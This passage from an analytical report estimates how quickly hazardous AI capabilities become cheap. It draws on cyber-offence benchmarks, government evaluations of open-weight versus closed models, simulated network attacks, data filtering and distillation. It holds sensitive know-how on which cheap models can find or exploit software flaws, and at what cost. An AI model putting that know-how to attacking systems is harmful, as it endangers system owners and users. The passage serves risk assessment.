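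The evidence that skills with checkable answers improve faster is indirect. Epoch AI found that the best general index score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers. But most of the benchmarks in the index also have checkable answers, so the acceleration doesn't show that other skills gained less. If the general rate already reflects rapid progress in mathematics and coding, cyber-offence might only keep up with it while biological assistance falls behind.

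Commercial demand could make some hazardous capabilities cheaper faster than others. Companies pay for software engineering, and this benefits cyber-offence because finding and exploiting a weakness draws on much the same knowledge as fixing one. They also pay for agents that work unattended, which benefits long autonomous action. Drug companies pay for help with biology, but there is no legitimate market for the parts specific to weapons, which developers try to suppress.

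Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) gives an example of a developer's priorities affecting scores. In most generations, Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general index predicts. A constant lead means a higher s(t) with s′ at zero, so it doesn't make the skill cheaper any faster. Claude's deficit in mathematics, however, seems to be shrinking. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general index, after larger gaps in earlier models, which would mean a positive s′ for mathematics in those models.

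**Scarce or filtered data.** Models can't easily learn skills that nobody has written down, and much practical laboratory skill passes from person to person. Records of people working through a task over several days are also rare. Developers can create scarcity deliberately by removing hazardous material before training. Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how much extra compute is needed to make up for this filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities.

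Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training process either ignored them or replaced them with a placeholder. They then estimated how little compute a model trained on the unfiltered pages would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, replacing the tokens made training about 7,000 times less efficient on medicine, compared with about 30 times for removing whole documents. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects.

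At 3× a year, general efficiency gains would take about eight years to cancel a 7,000-fold penalty and about three years to cancel a 30-fold one. The penalty also grew with model size, so extra compute helped less on the filtered subject. In the formula, filtering lowers b as well as s(t). These figures come from small models and might not hold for leading ones.

Filtering is also a change each developer makes once, so it slows the measured rate mainly while the practice is spreading. A single developer could undo the effect of everyone else's filtering by releasing a competent unfiltered model. Filtering suits biology better than cyber-offence, because removing everything useful for attacking software would probably remove much of what a good programmer needs.

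A model has to store in its parameters any fact it can recall unaided, including the rare ones that specialised biology depends on. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji et al., 2025) tested whether factual knowledge and programming need different splits between model size and amount of data. It compared splits at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and scored the models on 19 datasets. At a given budget, factual question answering benefited from more parameters and code from more data.

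This could have happened because the training mixture contained more factual text than code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of each at the smallest compute budget. The best model size shifted with the mixture, but at equal shares it was still larger for factual questions than for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

The result matters more for the cost of running a model than for the cost of training it. Developers often make models cheap to run by training a small one on far more data, which works better for coding than for factual recall. A small model might therefore match an older, larger one at programming well before it does so on obscure biology. The training compute needed for the two abilities needn't diverge as much, because a developer who wants factual knowledge can spend the same budget on a larger model with less data.

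**Distillation.** Developers usually distil a model by sending many prompts to a stronger teacher model, collecting its answers and training a student model to reproduce them. A developer with full access to the teacher can also use the probability it assigned to every possible next token, which gives the student more information than the text alone. In both cases, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on those prompts.

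Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, favours skills that ordinary answers often display, such as writing code, breaking a problem into steps or using software tools. The student won't learn facts that no prompt calls for or answers that the teacher refuses to give. Biological assistance should therefore transfer less well than cyber-offence, although refusals may limit the transfer of attack skills too. It is harder to predict how well long autonomous action will transfer, because a record of a completed task shows the student what to do but may contain few examples of recovering from the kinds of mistakes the student will make.

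There is little direct evidence on which skills transfer best. Rathi and Radford mention an experiment in which other researchers distilled a student model from one that had gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to remove chosen knowledge. The student could match a model trained only on harmless data. This suggests that a student can inherit gaps in its teacher's abilities, but the experiment doesn't compare different hazards.

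Distillation appears in the formula as an increase in s(t) for the skills it copies, because a student model's FLOP count excludes its teacher's. It works only once a stronger model has the skill, so it shortens the catch-up lag but doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the first model with that skill.

### When steady progress looks sudden

A capability can also seem to become cheap suddenly because of how evaluators score it. If they count only complete success, a model that completes 90% of a task scores the same as one that fails at the start. Small errors also accumulate over a long task, so the chance of finishing it can stay near zero for some time and then rise quickly as models improve.

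Ho and colleagues' formula can illustrate the effect for a benchmark with a slope of 3. If capability starts two units below the benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year, the predicted success rate goes from 0.2% to 5%, then to 50% and 95%. With ten attempts a year, an examiner would most likely see no successes in the first two years, about five in the third and nine or ten in the fourth.

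Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning they seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale, followed a smooth curve of this kind. With data from many model families, they could predict the rise using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small open model. Researchers still dispute whether this holds for all abilities that seem to appear suddenly.

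This affects the results of current cyber tests. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, counts only attempts that complete a whole scenario. In the results that Epoch AI collected, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. On "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model succeeded. The institute also counts how many steps a model completes, which can distinguish between models that never finish.

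This kind of scoring doesn't change the underlying rate of cost decline. If researchers fix a success rate, say 50%, and track how much compute it takes to reach it, they will still measure a steady rate when progress is steady. But they can't start measuring until some model succeeds. A model that scores zero could be one improvement away from success or many, so the early part of the trend is missing, and the first few cheap models to succeed may arrive close together. Ho and colleagues see a related problem in new benchmarks, whose difficulty their method probably overestimates when nearly every model scores close to zero. Researchers can start measuring earlier if they count completed steps, but the results will be misleading if the last few steps are much harder than the rest.

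## Cyber-offence

Cyber-offence has the best data of the three hazards because cheap and expensive models have often taken the same hacking tests. Many of the results come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also tests the same models on science, mathematics and ordinary programming, so its results can show whether cheaper models catch up sooner on hacking than on harmless skills. Nearly all the cheaper models are open-weight ones from Chinese developers, and the tests usually show how many months they take to catch up.

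### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the UK's first public estimate of this lag. It relies mainly on 70 "narrow" tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a web application. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them. The 18 easiest require a technical background but little security knowledge, and the 8 hardest require ten or more years in the field. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

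GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests had put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. GLM-5.2's lag was closer to seven months on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps.

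These lags are approximate, because AISI estimates them by finding a closed model with a similar score, and there may not be a close match. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That would allow a lag of five to eight months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory to score models twice, once on all of CAISI's benchmarks and once on the cyber benchmarks alone. GLM-5.2 is similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber. It was therefore six months behind in general and four months behind on cyber, so the hazardous capability spread about two months sooner.

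CAISI describes 15 benchmarks in the overall score, and 4 of them are cyber tests, so a comparison with harmless skills alone would probably show a slightly bigger difference.

Two months isn't much, though. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while Opus 4.6 solved 46% in results that CAISI published in May, so the two models match only loosely. Part of GLM-5.2's general deficit may also come from programming, since it did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test.

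Unlike CAISI's figures, Epoch AI's suggest that cyber ability spreads later than general ability, by two or three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached on Epoch's cyber index six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's general index, the average lag in early 2026 was four months. But the general figure averages several months of data, while the cyber figure comes from a single, later model. Neither CAISI nor Epoch AI finds a difference of more than about three months.

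The latest official figure is four to six months, which is within the range for harmless skills. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributed this figure to AISI in December 2026 and expected open models to match the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

### Where the gap is wider

In its evaluations before GLM-5.2, CAISI repeatedly found Chinese models that came close to the leading models on science questions but fell well short on hacking. GLM-5.2 was the exception among the open models it had tested. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quotes CAISI's 2025 report on three DeepSeek models, which found that the best American model solved 20% to 80% more of the software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The two performed similarly on science and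 general knowledge.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 83.8% on the science benchmark GPQA, compared with 86.9% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

Opus 4, a less capable closed model, is a more useful comparison because it gives some idea of the lag. Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken Opus 4 on GPQA, by 83.8% to 78.8%, but still trailed it on Cybench, by 40% to 46.9%. Its lag was therefore longer on hacking than on science, though these scores don't show by how many months.

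CAISI found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The model was about eight months behind overall, at the level of GPT-5, but the gap varied widely between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
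| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, a gap of 6 points. On the hacking puzzles the gap was 39 points, 71% to 32%, though CAISI estimated the 32% after running only some of the puzzles on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Percentage points understate differences between scores near 100%, so the odds of success are also worth comparing. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 gave 24 right answers for every wrong one and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave 9, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 2.7 times as high. On the hacking puzzles they were about 5.2 times as high. By this measure the cyber gap is about twice as large as the science gap, instead of more than six times as large. The calculation is rough because each benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

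DeepSeek was also weak outside hacking. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of harmless visual puzzles, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were about 4.4 times as high as DeepSeek's, nearly as wide a gap as on the hacking puzzles. CAISI uses a version of the test whose questions aren't public. DeepSeek did well on familiar kinds of exam and badly on some less familiar problems, and hacking may be one of the less familiar kinds.

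A model five months behind the leader can easily have half its score if the leader has just improved sharply. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the same month as V4 Pro, and AISI counts GPT-5.5's improvement on cyber tasks among the largest it has seen. CAISI's scores of 32% for V4 Pro and 71% for GPT-5.5 are therefore compatible with the five-month lag that AISI reports for V4 Pro.

The widest gap appeared in July 2026, when the two institutes tested a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model tries to turn each vulnerability into the most powerful attack it can and earns partial credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%,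 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The top stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 still scored a little under half as much as the leaders for partial progress, which a count of complete attacks would miss.

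Kimi K3 looks much stronger on Moonshot's own general benchmarks. Clark writes that it typically matches or trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on them, although he suspects that Moonshot tuned it to such tests. The Decoder suggests distillation as one reason for the contrast, because Anthropic's filters block the advanced hacking answers that a student model would need to copy. The joint assessment doesn't test this conjecture. It also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for the other models.

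Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows how much an open-weight model's success depends on task difficulty. Kimi K3 did well on the company's set of bounded technical tasks. It was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve any of the multi-stage problems in CyScenarioBench. Closed models had begun to solve those in early 2026, so open-weight models lagged by around half a year or less. Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, which requires original vulnerability research on real products, so the lag on that suite will remain unknown until an open model succeeds.

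Whether cyber-offence spreads sooner than general ability therefore depends on the model and the test. GLM-5.2 caught up slightly sooner on cyber in CAISI's data, while Kimi K2 Thinking caught up later. Kimi K3 is close behind on bounded tasks but far behind at building complete attacks on a modern browser. General scores also depend on the test, because an index with more exam questions and fewer novel problems will make most of these open models look stronger.

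The institutes tested the leading closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but these safeguards are active in the versions the public can use. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI checked its safeguards. For someone without privileged access, an open model may therefore be the first to offer a given ability, even if a closed model had it months earlier. AISI also says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Both points suggest that the lag relevant to misuse is shorter than the measured lag.

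### The price of a solved task

AISI also compared what the models cost to run, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold drop in four months. At that pace, the price would fall by a factor of about 15 (2.48^3) in a year, which is close to Epoch AI's general estimate of 13× a year.

In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months later, cost $0.28. The same calculation converts this 45-fold difference into a fall of about 9,000-fold a year. That rate is not credible, which is a reason to doubt the 15-fold figure too, since it comes from the same method.

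One problem, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5, is that the interval is short, so the annual rate depends heavily on the exact lag. Clark's reading allows a lag of eight months for V4-Pro, which would reduce the rate from 9,000-fold to 300-fold a year at the same price ratio. The less extreme estimate, for GLM-5.2, is also sensitive to the lag. Clark puts it at 4.3 months, and the extra third of a month lowers the rate from 15-fold to under 13-fold.

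The choice of starting model matters more, because most of the 45-fold saving disappears when the closed model isn't a flagship. AISI compared each open model with one of Anthropic's expensive flagships, which weren't necessarily the cheapest models able to do the work. CAISI instead looked for a closed model with similar ability and prices, and chose GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini and V4 Pro each solved about 32% of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond. Across seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive on tasks both models solved.

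Prices can also change when the model doesn't. At the list prices CAISI recorded in May, 100 million tokens from DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have cost $1.45 even if all of them had qualified for the lowest rate. In July, AISI estimated that a run of that length would cost $1.19 at current prices. DeepSeek had evidently lowered its price, which made hacking with its model cheaper without any technical advance. AISI notes that its own costs may have differed from the list prices because it ran the open models through other providers.

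AISI restricts the comparison to tasks that both models always solve, which makes it fair but excludes harder problems. An attacker working near the limit of a model's ability would also have to pay for failed attempts.

Newer price comparisons show that models can differ widely in cost at a single date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 experiment in which the Israeli company A Security had seven models attack web applications containing vulnerabilities it had planted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability. GLM 5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model at $9.54, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85. These figures exclude the cost of several parts of the system, so a full scan would cost more.

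Both open models found most of the vulnerabilities, but their prices differ 13-fold. A trend line from an older model would therefore be steep if it ended at DeepSeek and much flatter if it ended at GLM. Among closed models, the price may not fall at all from one generation to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that each success cost about the same with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

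AISI's pairs provide only two points per line, too few for the kind of trend that Epoch AI fitted for ordinary benchmarks.

None of these tests measures training compute, so they can't show how quickly the compute needed to train a cyber-capable model could fall below a FLOP threshold. They don't measure model size either, and open models aren't always small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, so few people could run it on their own hardware.

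### How fast the best models improve

Another way to look for unusually rapid progress in cyber-offence is to track only the leading models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* does this with time horizons. AISI assigned each task in its narrow suite the time a human expert would need. It then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

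In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't say whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar result from another group, Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals. The group found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

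The leading models improve partly through extra spending on training, so a doubling time doesn't measure how fast costs decline. The token limit holds one part of the running cost steady, but the price per token can still change and training compute can still grow.

The doubling time is still useful for comparing cyber with another skill, because extra spending on training should help both. AISI applied the same 80% standard to METR's data on software engineering and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, not counting Mythos Preview. That is slightly shorter than the 4.7 months for cyber, so until February 2026 there was no sign that hacking was improving faster than ordinary programming. But programming has also improved quickly, so the comparison can't show whether both are improving faster than skills that are harder to check automatically.

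The data since then are hard to interpret because the tests have become too easy for the models. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Experts have timed little more than a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. The earlier trend is more robust, since removing any one model leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

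A shorter lag in months can also result from a faster-moving frontier. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an open model 4 or 5 months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leader can. If the horizon was doubling every 8 months in 2025, as AISI then believed, an open model 6 to 10 months behind could also handle tasks roughly half as long. On those figures, the lag shrank only because the frontier sped up, and open models were no closer to it in ability.

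AISI's later estimate makes this less certain because it also covers 2025. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, the leader's horizon in 2025 would have been 2.4 to 4.4 times that of the open models, and the open models would really have gained ground since.

### Whether small models find the same flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic restricted access to the model. If much smaller models could have found the same vulnerabilities, this part of cyber-offence was already cheap.

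Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of it was. He works at AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic had showcased a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort's team extracted the function that contained it and asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess the code. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

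The models' results varied much more on a subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Only one of the eight, another small model with 5.1 billion parameters active at a time, worked out the whole problem. One model had correctly assessed the FreeBSD flaw but classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort concludes that cyber ability is "jagged", meaning that the best model for one task may be poor at another.

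After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD code after the flaw had been fixed. Fort then ran six models three times each on the flawed and the fixed versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs but also flagged the fixed code in 12 of 18, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter much more in a search of a whole program. If a program had 10,000 functions and one real flaw, a model that wrongly flagged two-thirds of the safe functions would produce more than 6,600 false reports. The rate on ordinary code may be far lower, because Fort's fixed version closely resembles the flawed one and the prompt may have encouraged the models to find something. Even so, a 100% hit rate on a function that someone else selected is weak evidence of the cost of finding that function.

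The main objection to Fort's experiment in the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* is that Mythos had to find the flaws in large bodies of code, while the small models received the relevant passage along with context and hints. Fort acknowledges in his article that the models weren't searching whole programs, and that a well-designed system would have to narrow the search first.

In a comment on the essay, he called the small-model tests "toy experiments" and pointed instead to AISLE's record on real software. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE has found more than 200 published vulnerabilities with widely available models or ones derived from open models. The objection about snippets does not apply to these results, but they come from a system that specialists designed, and an attacker who downloaded one of the models would not get that system with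 it.

A better test gives every model the same system and the whole program. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran such a test at the security company Hacktron, counting how many of 15 known vulnerabilities in an open-source web application each of eight models rediscovered. The models couldn't look up the answers, because they had no internet access and the fixes had appeared after their training data ended. The best closed models still found more, but by a narrow margin. However, the program was fairly small, and Hacktron's system was already good at directing such a search.

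Fort's result may not show a fall in cost. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which all found the FreeBSD flaw, were available in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Recognising this flaw in a short piece of code never required a model like Mythos, so the cheap models weren't catching up with it on that step. Any expensive steps would come before or after it.

After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a working attack. Fort's team asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they reasoned competently. None arrived at the approach Mythos had used to overcome the main obstacle, although some proposed untested alternatives. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which covers Fort's study and another replication, notes that Mythos could still be better at building usable attacks. The later ExploitBench results support this distinction between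 finding flaws and exploiting them. The benchmark gives each model a known vulnerability, yet the best open model failed to produce a complete attack on any of the 41 tasks.

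## Long autonomous tasks

The open models that failed to build a complete browser attack still finished many of the earlier stages. Long autonomous tasks are hard in the same way, because each step depends on the ones before it. Someone using a chatbot can check an answer before acting on it, but when a system works alone for hours, its mistakes affect later steps.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 32 steps, one failure ruins it, and a model succeeds at each step with probability p, regardless of earlier steps. The model then completes the task with probability p^32. A model that is 98% reliable at each step completes it 52% of the time, while one that is 95% reliable completes it 19% of the time. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by only about three percentage points.

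Long tasks should therefore become cheap later than short questions, but this doesn't mean that their cost falls more slowly. Suppose cheap models always reach a given reliability per step eight months after the leaders. They will then be eight months behind on both single questions and 32-step tasks, even if they score 3 points lower on the questions and 33 points lower on the tasks. The lag would be longer on long tasks only if cheap models were worse at something that short questions don't require.

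Recovering from mistakes could be that skill. Capable agents notice and repair many of their errors, which is the main objection to the simple calculation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better "ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use. If a model gets 5% of steps wrong but fixes four out of five of those errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes the 32-step task 72% of the time, compared with 19% if it fixes none. A test of short questions might not distinguish a model that fixes its errors from one that doesn't.

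The assumption that every step carries the same risk of failure is also doubtful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would have produced mixed results on nearly all the tasks, so many of GPT-5's failures must come from particular obstacles it can't get past.

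### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI tests models on long cyber tasks using "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The models start with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

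On one of AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, but on AISI's narrow tasks it had matched models only four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best at cyber tasks. AISI found broadly similar results on its other simulated networks, but it treats the longer lag as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

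The averages also allow a rough check of the error calculation. If every step succeeds with the same probability p and an attempt ends at the first failure, a model completes p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p) steps on average. An average of 11 steps then implies a reliability of about 92% per step, 17 steps implies 96%, and 28.5 steps implies 99.3%. A fairly small difference in reliability could therefore produce the whole spread in average steps completed.

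But with a 96% success rate per step, Kimi K3 should have completed the attack in about 2.5 of its ten attempts, and it completed it in one. The leading models should have completed it in about eight of ten, slightly more than the best of them did. The later steps may be harder than the earlier ones, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

GLM-5.2's progress also suggests a particular obstacle. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. AISI can't tell whether models stall like this because they lack the cyber skill for one step or because they can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting because one improvement could carry a cheap model much further if a single step is blocking it, whereas a general weakness at long tasks would probably take longer to fix.

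The test is also easier than a real attack. The network has no active defenders, models are not penalised for setting off alerts, and the designers built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot has since released the model's weights under a custom licence, so other companies can run it on their own hardware. Willison (2026) reports that Z.ai has also released an open model since July, GLM-5.4, which runs some of its layers several times to gain depth without adding parameters.

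### The same gap on harmless software

If cheap models struggle with long tasks in general, they should also fall behind on harmless ones. CAISI's PortBench tests this. Each task gives the model a working command-line program to rewrite in another programming language, and the score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train their models on it.

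The table compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview on PortBench and four other tests. The last column divides Mythos Preview's odds of success by GLM-5.2's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 2.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 2.9 |
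| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 5.6 |

The two models score nearly the same on science questions, but the widest gap in the table is on a harmless programming task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also lead GLM-5.2 by more on PortBench than on the hacking puzzles. The ratios are approximate because PortBench and ExploitBench give partial credit, and because the later joint assessment put GLM-5.2 slightly higher on ExploitBench, at 24%.

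GLM-5.2 did worse on PortBench than on other harmless tests, so part of the apparent gap on cyber tests may reflect the length or unfamiliarity of the tasks rather than the hazardous nature of hacking. PortBench can't separate the effects of length and unfamiliarity, because rewriting a program takes many steps and the test's questions are private.

Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on PortBench. This suggests that familiarity with the tasks matters. *How far behind are open models* supports this, finding that open models are almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks. But AISI's narrow cyber tasks are private too, and GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on those. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't easily explain the extra three months on the simulated network, which could come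 from the length of the attack or from a single difficult step.

### Time horizons of open and closed models

METR's time horizons cover more open models than the network tests do. METR fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then reads off the task lengths at which the curve predicts 50% and 80% success. METR doesn't count work as a long task if people could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

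The table pairs each of four open-weight models with the earlier closed model whose 50% horizon was closest to its own. All the figures come from METR's original set of tasks.

| Open-weight model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Closest earlier closed model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 18 min | 4 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | 19 min | 3 min | 6 months |
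| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 32 min | 4 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (Oct 2024) | 30 min | 5 min | 7 months |
| gpt-oss-120b (Aug 2025) | 45 min | 7 min | o1 (Dec 2024) | 41 min | 6 min | 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 58 min | 12 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 56 min | 15 min | 9 months |

The lag seems to grow steadily from six months to nine, but this depends on which closed model each open model is matched with. Measuring from the first closed model to equal or exceed each open one gives lags of between five and seven months. Either way, the lags are longer than the usual lag of about four months on general indexes.

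AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar difference in 2025. Open models lagged by four months on the Artificial Analysis index and by at most eight months on METR's tasks. AISI suggests this may be because developers of open models tune them more heavily to popular benchmarks, or because the models struggle more with long tasks. PortBench does not rule out either explanation.

The horizons also show how far open models trailed closed ones at a given date. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3's 50% horizon was 44% as long as that of o1, the best closed model METR had measured. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking's was only 20% as long as Opus 4.5's, which was 4 hours 49 minutes. The gap was narrower at 80% reliability. Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon was 12 minutes, 38% as long as the 32 minutes of the best closed model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

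Comparing the two horizons provides another check on the error calculation. If models failed at a constant rate throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). It was about 21% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 9% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 can complete some tasks that take people hours, but it fails more than 20% of much shorter ones. This again suggests that failures come from obstacles in particular tasks.

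The relevant time horizon depends on the use. Someone who can retry a task and recognise a success may need a success rate of only 50% or less. A system that has to avoid detection may get only one chance, so the 80% horizon is a better guide, though even 80% reliability may be too low.

There is less evidence on small models. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and the smaller, cheaper o4-mini. The 50% horizon was 94 minutes for o3 and 79 for o4-mini, so a cheaper model had most of the leading model's horizon from the start. Alibaba's open Qwen models stayed at 72 billion parameters between June and September 2024, while their horizon rose from about two minutes to five. These are only two pairs of models, and one involves very short tasks, so they can't establish a yearly rate.

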